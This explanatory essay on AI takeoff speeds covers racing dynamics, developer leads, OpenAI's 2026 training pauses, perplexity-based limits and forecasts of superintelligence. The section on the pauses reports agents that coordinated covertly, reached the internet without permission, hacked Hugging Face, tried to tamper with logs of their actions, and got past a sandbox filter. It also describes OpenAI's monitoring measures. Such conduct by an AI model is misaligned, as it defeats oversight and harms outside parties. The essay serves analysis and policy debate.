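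Suppose everyone knows how able each team is. The team in second place can win only by giving up more safety than the leader does. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team gets at most s − lead by overtaking and (1 − e) × s by letting the leader win. It therefore stays behind as long as s is no greater than lead ÷ e, and the leader can afford exactly that much:

leader's safety = lead in ability ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)

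With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. The table shows the average chance of disaster when each team's ability is a random number between 0 and 1, or between 0 and 4 in the last row.

| Assumptions | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, teams know nobody's ability, not even their own | 50% | 80% |
| Full enmity, teams know everyone's ability | 67% | 83% |
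| Half enmity, teams know everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |
| Full enmity, teams know everyone's ability, skill varies four times as much | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. So does more information about where the teams stand, which *Racing to the precipice* calls surprising. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a much stronger reason to cut safety than a team that doesn't know its position, which cuts less because it can't be sure that doing so will change the result.

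The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that teams can work faster by taking fewer safety precautions, and it doesn't include a timescale, so it can't show how many months a race would save. *ai race*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the model applies to technologies whose first developer gets a disproportionate share of the benefits. If rivals could catch up within weeks and divide the market, companies would have less reason to take risks to finish first. Customers also avoid unreliable products, so some work on safety helps a company compete.

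### What a lead is worth

In the model, a leader can be more careful if it has a larger lead. In real life, people usually measure leads in months, but the same number of months is worth more when progress is faster:

gap in progress = lead in time × pace of progress

The table shows how far ahead a three-month lead puts a developer. It uses the earlier rule of thumb that a year of progress at the old pace multiplies effective compute by ten.

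| Pace of progress | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace | Gap in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 3 | 1.8 times |
| Twice the old pace | 6 | 3.2 times |
| Ten times the old pace | 30 | about 320 times |

Davidson and Houlden thought that about six years of progress might separate expert-level AI researchers from something like superintelligence. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, which is more than 40% of that gap.

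Takeoff could therefore be gradual worldwide and still leave one developer far ahead. Kokotajlo (2019) used historical analogies to argue for this possibility in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else.

He later found a flaw in the argument, explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A lead doesn't stay the same length when everyone speeds up. He compares the leading project and its rival to two cars pushed by a strong wind, which represents public discoveries. These might provide 90% of the leader's new ideas.

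Suppose the leader starts three years ahead, and progress then becomes ten times as fast. In the next year, the leader makes what used to be ten years' worth of progress, nine of them from public ideas. Its rival uses the same public ideas and adds half a year's worth of its own. The gap grows from 3 to 3.5 years' worth of progress, but at its new speed the rival can cover that in about four and a half months.

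If the leader speeds up because of its own AI and keeps the results secret, its lead grows instead. For example, if it is three months ahead and becomes ten times as fast while its rival continues at the old pace, then three months later the rival is 30 months behind at its current pace. Whether faster progress lengthens or shortens a lead therefore depends mostly on how quickly ideas spread. Even if they spread immediately, a rival may need a fixed amount of time to use them, since it still has to train a new model.

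Gloor points out that the rest of the world also sees progress only at intervals, because developers don't release a new system every day. At the old pace, a model released two months after the last one would have about 1.5 times as much effective compute behind it, but at ten times that pace it would have about 46 times as much. Even if the developer's internal progress were smooth, its customers and rivals would see large jumps.

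Gloor thinks a project only two months ahead could gain a decisive advantage in this way, without a sudden breakthrough. Very advanced AI might also favor attack over defense, in which case a smaller lead would be enough. He presents these as intuitions and asks readers not to put much weight on them. Competition also encourages developers to release improved versions more often, which could make the jumps between versions smaller.

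### How fast do rivals catch up?

Reasoning models are a good historical test because OpenAI tried to keep its method secret. It released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without publishing the training recipe, and it hid most of the model's reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a preview of its own reasoning model ready in November, and Google followed in December. In January 2025, less than seven weeks after OpenAI released the full version of o1, DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched it on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek also published its method and let anyone download the model. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February.

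Rivals therefore needed two to five months from the first preview. They had no access to OpenAI's recipe, but they knew the approach worked, so they knew what to pursue. Once DeepSeek published its method, other developers could start from that.

By late 2026, developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were a few months behind the best companies. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) reports a longer lag in cybersecurity, of six to seven months in October. A rival can apparently match a leader's general test scores well before it matches all of the leader's abilities. The leading companies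 are even closer to each other, with the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly equal on Epoch's index.

These lags are about what one would expect from the estimates of catch-up progress by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If the computing needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold a year, then

time to catch up = log(leader's compute ÷ rival's compute) ÷ log(yearly fall in compute needed)

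A rival with half as much computing power would need two to three months to catch up, and one with a tenth as much would need seven to ten. The lag is longer if the computing power needed for a given capability falls more slowly than these figures assume. If that requirement falls sixfold each year, a rival with a tenth of the computing power would need about 15 months.

The record supports Christiano's expectation that no company stays far ahead for long when rivals can see what it has done, though less well in hardware. In 2021, he predicted that competition would erode the chip designer Nvidia's high profit margins and that its shares would do worse than those of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Nvidia's shares did far better than TSMC's over the next four years. Competitors can copy an idea in months, but they need much longer to design chips, win customers over to new software and secure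 factory space.

### Do unreleased models hide longer leads?

All these lags are between released models, but a company can use a model internally for months before it releases it. The real lag is

real lag = lag between releases + leader's delay before release − rival's delay before release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. Its work on reasoning also seems to have begun long before o1. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an internal project called Q*, which many people now consider a forerunner of o1. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, but 14 months after the Reuters report.

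Delaying a model's release matters more once AI does much of the research. Suppose a leader waits six months to release its model, its rival waits one month, and the rival's release comes three months after the leader's. The rival is then eight months behind in development. If AI has doubled the pace of research, that gap amounts to 16 months of progress at the old pace. During the delay, the leader's researchers work with the better model while everyone else works with older ones. Rivals also can't train their own models on the outputs of a system they can't use, and they may not know that a new method works.

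Leading companies will have stronger reasons to keep models to themselves as AI gets better at research. A company short of chips may earn more in the long run by using its best model for its own research than by renting it to customers. It may also want more time for safety tests, or want to keep its methods secret, as Anthropic did when it removed details from METR's assessment that could have helped other developers.

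Results in mathematics give some evidence of how close the leading companies' internal models are. An Anthropic employee used internal models to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis only about six weeks after OpenAI's partial result. This suggests that neither company was far ahead in mathematics, although a single problem is a poor measure of general ability, and OpenAI's publication may have helped with the proof.

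Secrecy has limits, too. Researchers change jobs and take their knowledge with them, and several companies may find the same improvement independently. Companies also need income to pay for chips. One that kept its best model to itself for six months would lose customers to rivals, who could spend the money on catching up. The pressure to release models would weaken if investors paid for chips without waiting for revenue, or if one company's internal research became so fast that it no longer needed to sell its best model.

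## Could developers choose to gain capabilities more slowly?

Developers could make takeoff slow by holding back, even if faster progress were technically possible. In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training twice, and Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. But the leading developers have not agreed on any limit to their models' capabilities.

### What restraint requires

A developer that holds back gives up improvements, along with the income and research help they would bring. Rivals make holding back harder. In the racing model, a leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. Rivals can now match a leader's general test scores within months. A developer has more reason to hold back if it can check that its rivals are also doing so.

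The checks have to be quick, because a developer gains more from the same head start when progress is faster. Suppose one developer secretly carries on after the others stop, and the others take two months to notice. At ten times the old pace, that developer gains what used to be 20 months of progress. Inspections that are good enough today could therefore be far too slow during a fast takeoff.

Developers also need a limit they can measure, because "slower" is too vague to enforce. Chips are easy to count, but a limit on chips wouldn't cover improvements in algorithms, which Kaplan considers the main source of recent gains. A limit on dangerous abilities would be closer to what people worry about, but a developer can test for those only after training the model.

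### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause followed a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents. As Chan and colleagues describe it, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that it intended to work separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

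On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave another reason for the pause. Early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold that OpenAI's safety policy sets for hacking ability. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to gather evidence that its models would behave as intended. Many other Astra jobs had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems.

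OpenAI used the time to isolate risky programs from the internet and extend its monitoring. Detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. It expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers.

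A second incident followed on September 20. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent was practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the filter that kept it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not get online, and that its monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

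The company stopped that run, then stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Before restarting, it wanted to confirm that it had closed the gap and to have testers attack the system again. The pause ended on October 1. Later that month, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI would no longer let its frontier models access the internet during training.

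### Anthropic's position

Anthropic did not join the August pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company said it did not need to slow down. In February, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace.

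In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. This is compatible with the company's February decision, since a company can refuse to stop alone and still want everyone to slow down together. Kaplan says the company is concerned because researchers are still unsure how to make AI behave as intended, so developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight.

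Critics doubt that AI companies will slow down if each waits for the others to do so first. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues that companies keep handing research over to AI because each sees itself as racing against even more reckless rivals.

Anthropic's argument is strongest for long pauses. A leader that stopped alone for six months could lose its lead, and with it much of its influence over how others develop AI. A two-week pause would rarely make that much difference, and OpenAI took one without any promise from its rivals.

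### The perplexity proposal

OpenAI has since proposed a measure for a common limit. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by their perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text it has not seen before and gives a probability to every possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

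perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

Developers would measure perplexity after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning. Pachocki thinks most other methods only make use of the intelligence that comes from pretraining. He published OpenAI's figures even though competitors can use them to see more clearly where the company stands.

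In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated November 30, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass a limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They argue that without shared rules, cautious developers would fall behind.

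They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not propose a value for this limit, name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It may also be hard to agree on whether monitoring still works. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on the reasoning that models write out, and Fortune (2026) notes research showing that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's goals.

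Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. He adds that it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's further objection that developers could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train models.

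Past models support his first objection. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that perplexity also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit near GPT-4's level would have ruled out the larger GPT-4.5 but allowed most of OpenAI's other progress in those years, including its first reasoning models.

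Perplexity has fallen steeply since GPT-5.3, so a limit based on it would have more effect now. The exact figures are uncertain because OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text, and models that divide text into tokens differently are hard to compare. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus still thinks limits should be based on perplexity much more than on compute, since much of the recent acceleration seems to have come from using compute more efficiently.

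*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how a developer could game a limit on pre-training perplexity. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice this. It would be harder to judge a company that started training its models to predict several tokens at once, because the company might have good technical reasons to do so. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out any abilities the company has hidden.

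### How much would a limit slow takeoff?

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how fast AI could improve under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose about 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores (95% interval 35–75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The table shows how this would affect takeoffs of different lengths if the limit stayed in place throughout.

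| Takeoff without a limit | With a limit | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 5–11 months |
| 1 year | 1.9 years | 1.3–2.9 years |
| 2 years | 3.8 years | 2.7–5.7 years |

A limit on perplexity could therefore stretch a one-year takeoff into a slow one, but a four-month takeoff would probably still be fast. The real delay could be shorter, because companies under a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think it is plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for such training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could probably build even smarter AI without breaking the limit.

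A limit could also make progress more sudden later, because it creates an overhang of methods that developers have discovered but aren't allowed to use. Suppose a company spends a year under the limit and finds ways to train models six times as efficiently. Once the limit loosens, the company could use all of these methods in its next training run and make up much of the lost progress within months. A rival that stole the methods could do the same.

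Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on pretraining algorithms to reduce this overhang. That limit would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can measure a finished model more easily than they can find out what researchers have learned. Even without it, Larsen and colleagues support the perplexity limit, arguing that it would still provide extra time and that developers could loosen it gradually. Almost every other way of slowing AI also creates an overhang. For example, a company that moves chips out of AI research can move them back, and one that delays a release still has the model.

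### What governments could do

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before an intelligence explosion begins, because progress during one would outpace ordinary policymaking. The group includes OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, so its proposals have some support inside both companies. Above all, the group wants governments to be able to see how far companies have automated their research. Existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI that companies use internally or do not specify what to report.

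Companies would report standard figures to governments and independent auditors, including:

- how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers
- what share of research contributions comes from AI, and how fast algorithms are improving
- how they decide to use a new model internally, how they oversee it and what incidents it has caused

The spending figures would help economists estimate returns to research effort and find bottlenecks, while the other indicators could show early that progress is accelerating. Anthropic already publishes one such indicator voluntarily. It reports that the share of research work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Governments could also require outside tests before a company uses a model internally, or place inspectors inside companies, as American regulators do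 at nuclear plants.

With this information, governments could set conditions for further development, such as good monitoring of automated research or a cap on how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Chan and colleagues also suggest preparing ways to pause particular computing jobs in data centres and to verify agreements between companies or countries. They acknowledge that delay would postpone benefits such as medical cures, and that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except the one it favours.

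So far, the American government has mostly left restraint to the companies. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Days later, Trump rejected cooperation with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). Chinese developers are only a few months behind, so American companies could lose their lead if the United States alone slowed down for long.

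OpenAI supports voluntary standards with or without government help, and says it will also advocate international rules on when development should slow or stop. Linch wants governments to build the technical means to verify a slowdown within weeks or months, and to plan how to persuade or compel other countries to join it.

### Are short pauses good evidence of restraint?

OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work while its rivals continue. The company says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and in August it reported large costs and delays to its research. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, has written publicly that the idea of "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes the stakes seriously (Willison, 2026). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he hopes the industry slows down.

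Still, the pauses lasted only about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year. Even if they had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, pauses of this length would extend a one-year takeoff by less than four weeks. The new monitoring could cause a longer delay. If it increased the computing power needed for all the company's work by 20%, the same chips would do 17% less work. In Greenblatt's model, software progress would then be 8% slower if only experiments lost computing power, and 17% slower if AI research labour also fell by 17%. A one-year takeoff would take between 1 and 2.5 months longer.

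OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to stop. Its agents had broken into another company, and it could not be sure of containing them if training continued. Slowing down to give the rest of the world time to adapt is different, because a developer might have to give up a capability it believes it can develop safely. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by late November.

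A company would also lose more progress from a pause of the same length during takeoff. If progress were ten times as fast, 11 days of lost work would equal almost four months of progress at the old pace, and a company might refuse to lose that much unless its rivals stopped too. The 2026 pauses are therefore good evidence that companies will stop briefly after an alarming incident, but weak evidence that they would hold back for months while competitors carried on.

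## What must be true for takeoff to be slow, or fast?

Forecasts of slow and fast takeoff differ in their assumptions about how wide the capability gap is, how quickly AI crosses it, what effect competition has and how soon people put new systems to use. Christiano's gradual takeoff is one slow scenario. Another comes from a 2023 argument for developing AI early, and a third from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff, as do Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, whose detailed scenario *AI 2027* (2025) has superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. Davidson's compute-centric model allows for both slow and fast takeoff.

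| Scenario | Capability gap | Speed of crossing it | Competition | Use in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Many small steps | Rises smoothly over years | Somebody builds each weaker version first | Keeps up with each new generation |
| Early start, slow takeoff | Smooth, without a large overhang | Limited by the supply of chips | A few developers can coordinate | Early releases help people adapt |
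| AI as Normal Technology | Wide, and perhaps never fully crossed | Limited by experience from real use | Cannot make customers adapt quickly | Takes decades |
| Davidson | About 10,000 times more effective compute | Rises as AI helps with research | Drives up investment | Ignored in the main model |
| AI 2027 | More than a century of human research | Rises up to 2,000-fold | A close rival discourages a pause | Mostly follows superintelligence |
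| Yudkowsky | A modest change opens up many fields | Jumps at a threshold | Rivals overlook the change | Too late to matter |

### Gradual takeoff

Christiano's slow takeoff requires weaker AI to change the economy before much stronger AI replaces the weaker systems. Competition gives developers a reason to build the weaker systems first, but it doesn't guarantee that customers will have time to use them.

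Christiano now takes a very fast takeoff seriously. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview from November 16 (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Takeoff would then probably be fast by his own test, because world output would not have had time to double over four years first. Competitors would still have built weaker systems beforehand, as he predicted, but those systems would not yet have transformed the world.

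### Starting early to go slowly

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". Two people outside the company set out the strongest case they could find for this view in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, though they did not fully accept it.

They argue that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can run experiments on very powerful systems and governments can respond to products that already exist. It could therefore be worth reaching early general AI sooner if takeoff then lasted longer.

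An early start might lengthen takeoff in two ways. Developers would have fewer spare chips for a new system to use, so the hardware overhang would be smaller. They might also find it easier to coordinate, because in 2023 there were only a few leading developers, all Western and most openly concerned about safety.

A commenter estimated how much time a pause would gain and lose on this view. The commenter assumed that algorithms and hardware contribute equally to progress, and that a six-month pause stops work on algorithms while hardware keeps improving. Developers would then gain six months now but lose about three months later, when they catch up using the better hardware. Pausing would be a mistake only if a month during takeoff were worth more than two months before it.

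Another commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Recent events support this. Companies used up much of the hardware overhang by keeping their chips busy, but better algorithms drove much of the later progress, and starting early does not stop AI from finding more of them. Coordination has also become harder, since Chinese developers are only a few months behind.

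The plan always depended on coordination. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that developers could agree to cap how much frontier capabilities grow each year. Altman and Brockman were still calling for agreed limits in November 2026.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing better methods, turning them into products and getting people to use those products. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if the methods improve quickly, because people and organisations change slowly.

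Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly in areas such as medicine, where mistakes can be disastrous and regulators want evidence.

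They also doubt that AI will become superintelligent in the usual sense. Developers learn from real use how to make a system reliable, so slow adoption would also slow the technology's development. In some fields, such as forecasting elections, outcomes may depend so much on chance that AI could do little better than skilled people with good tools. Narayanan has since defended the slow view by arguing that people will keep doing the hard-to-specify work between automated tasks.

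Their case for slow adoption is strongest for hospitals, schools and government offices and weakest for AI research. An AI company can give its own researchers a new model as soon as it is ready, without persuading customers or regulators. The heavy use of coding agents at OpenAI and Anthropic shows that adoption there can take only months.

AI's abilities could improve rapidly even if adoption is slow. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, thinks many people who expect AGI soon worry little about it because they expect AI to need a long time to change the physical world.

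### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy calculates takeoff time by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the increase in effective compute that developers need to go from training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to training AI that can do all of them. At the 20% point, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if organisations used it wherever it was profitable.

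Davidson's best guess for the distance is a factor of 10,000, but he considers anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. The evidence points in different directions:

- **Language models:** GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cover the distance, which gives a factor of about 90,000.
- **Brains:** People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher on average. If the trend continued, a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, which he thinks would be enough. This suggests a factor of only 10 to 100.
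- **Long tasks:** If AI can learn 20% of tasks from exercises that take seconds but needs month-long exercises for the rest, the factor could exceed 100,000.
- **Half-automated jobs:** Companies find it hard to hand over only part of a job. AI that can do so without a major reorganisation may already be close to doing the whole job, which suggests a smaller factor.

The comparison of brains treats intelligence as a single quantity, but AI can be much better than people at one task and much worse at another. It might therefore do 20% of tasks long before it can do the rest.

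To calculate the speed, Davidson multiplies software efficiency, computing power per dollar and spending on the largest training run. Their growth rates therefore add up:

growth of effective compute = growth of software efficiency + growth of computing per dollar + growth of spending

He assumes that investment speeds up once AI can do about 6% of tasks and investors recognise its potential. Without any help from AI, the inputs would then grow roughly as follows.

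| Input | Growth from human effort alone |
|---|---|
| Software efficiency | Doubles every 2.2 years |
| Computing power per dollar | Doubles every 3 years at first, then faster |
| World spending on computing | Doubles every 3 years |
| Share of chips used for the largest training run | Triples each year until it reaches a limit |

Effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold a year once the largest training run can no longer take a bigger share of the chips. Overall, a tenfold increase takes about two years, so a 10,000-fold increase takes about eight.

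AI shortens this time through three feedback loops. It helps improve software, helps design better chips, and raises world output, which pays for larger training runs. In the model, automating half of research tasks raises research output 2- to 8-fold, depending on how many AI workers there are, and automating 75% raises it 4- to 64-fold. Davidson guesses that without more equipment, even unlimited AI labour would make chip research only about 100 times as productive.

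A more detailed version of the model gives a takeoff of 12 years with human effort alone and 5 years with AI's help. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs, and the median fell to about three years, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. AI could be doing 40% of AI research when it can do 20% of all tasks.

The table gives approximate chances that takeoff from 20% to 100% of tasks lasts less than a given time.

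| Takeoff lasts less than | Simulations | Davidson's own view | His view, counting only tasks in software and chip research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15% | 25% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 10 years | 85% | 80% | 70% |

His own view includes possibilities that the model leaves out. He thinks there is about a 6% chance of a sudden jump near human level, equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. Otherwise, he expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulations, because developers need time to gather data and put AI to work.

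Early general AI can do somewhere between 20% and 100% of tasks, so Davidson's measure starts before takeoff in the usual sense. He separately estimates the time from AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a professional to superintelligence. His best guess is less than a year, unless people deliberately slow down. By the time AI can do all those tasks, it would have increased the labour available for software research more than tenfold, and the first doubling of software efficiency might take a month or less. He thinks progress would more likely than not keep accelerating, and that superintelligence could arrive within a year even if experiments and long training runs caused delays.

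Davidson allows for an exception if human-level AI needs unusually little compute to train. Developers might then build it before they own enough chips to run a large AI workforce. This now looks unlikely, given Chan and colleagues' estimate that OpenAI could run millions of AI researchers.

### What 2026 has changed in Davidson's model

Several of Davidson's inputs are now out of date. He deliberately chose a cautious rate for recent software progress, with efficiency doubling every 2.5 years. Later estimates for language models range from a doubling about every eight months to one in less than five months. He also put the whole AI market at $10 billion to $100 billion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone have since reached the top of that range.

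In Davidson's main simulations, AI that can do all cognitive tasks arrives in 2043. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that both compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson expected, and that with newer data his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Takeoff also gets shorter if effective compute grows tenfold a year, because human effort alone would then increase it 10,000-fold in four years rather than eight. In Davidson's simulations, AI's help makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast, which would reduce four years to about 19 months. This estimate is rough because some of the recent growth already came from AI's help and spending cannot keep rising at its recent rate.

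If capable AI is easier to build than Davidson thought, the remaining gap may be narrower too. In a version of his model where the median compute needed for human-level AI was 100,000 times smaller, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. Since AI is already close to early general AI in 2026, this version now looks more realistic than the main one.

His estimate of the distance is no better supported than it was in 2023, because nobody can measure what share of cognitive tasks AI can do. His figure for software returns, 1.25 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research effort, is within the range of later estimates. The model leaves out training data and practice tasks, which developers now spend heavily on.

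### The AI 2027 forecast

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate the time from a "superhuman coder" to superintelligence. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do all the programming in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, but 30 times as fast and with many copies running at once. For each later step, they estimate how long people would need without AI's help or more chips, and how much AI would speed up the work.

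| Next milestone | Time for people alone | Speedup from AI during the step | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as good as the best AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | July 2027 |
| AI far better than the best AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | April 2028 |

The three steps add up to 118 years of human research, which AI completes about 13 months after the superhuman coder appears in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland also give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already as good as the best researcher, in which case the first step takes no time.

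Making programming about 100 times as fast initially makes research only five times as fast, because people still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. Further acceleration depends on AI getting better at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill that forecasters call research taste.

The forecast is very uncertain. Its 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. For the final step, the range for how long people working alone would take is 2.4 years to a million years.

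In the scenario, China steals the leading American company's model early in 2027 and stays a few months behind. Signs then appear that the company's AI is working against its developers, but the fear of losing the race makes it hard to stop development. Factories full of robots transform the world only in 2028, after superintelligence arrives.

### How the team has revised its forecast

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, revised its forecast toward a slower takeoff. The original forecast assumed that each doubling of AI's research speedup would take about 70% as long as the last. In the new median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if better research taste is the only source of progress. Doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations.

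Eli Lifland, a member of the team, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of AI taking over all programming, and a 60% chance within three years. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview recorded before the latest revisions, he gave a median of two years and roughly a 20% chance of more than ten.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the team's scenario. At that pace, takeoff would last from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. By August the figure had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The update also accounts for the time it takes to train a new model with improved methods, which the team had previously left out. This made very fast takeoffs less likely.

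METR's report on Anthropic then sharply changed the forecast. In August, even the team's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. METR's estimates implied that it already was, about five months ahead of the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace all human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every cognitive task will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

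If AI reached both milestones in 2027, it would go from replacing AI researchers to beating experts in virtually every field within a year, though an earlier date doesn't by itself shorten takeoff. The revision relies heavily on METR's judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration. If AI caused only half of it, as Tadepalli's calculation suggests, the speedup from AI would be about 1.45 times instead of 1.7, and the case for such an early date would be weaker.

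Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives less than a 50% chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, whereas Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

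A slower path could still lead to extremely capable AI. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) projects that AI will do over 99% of AI research by late 2032, and that research output will be 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. This doesn't require AI to do all programming or to have better research taste than any person.

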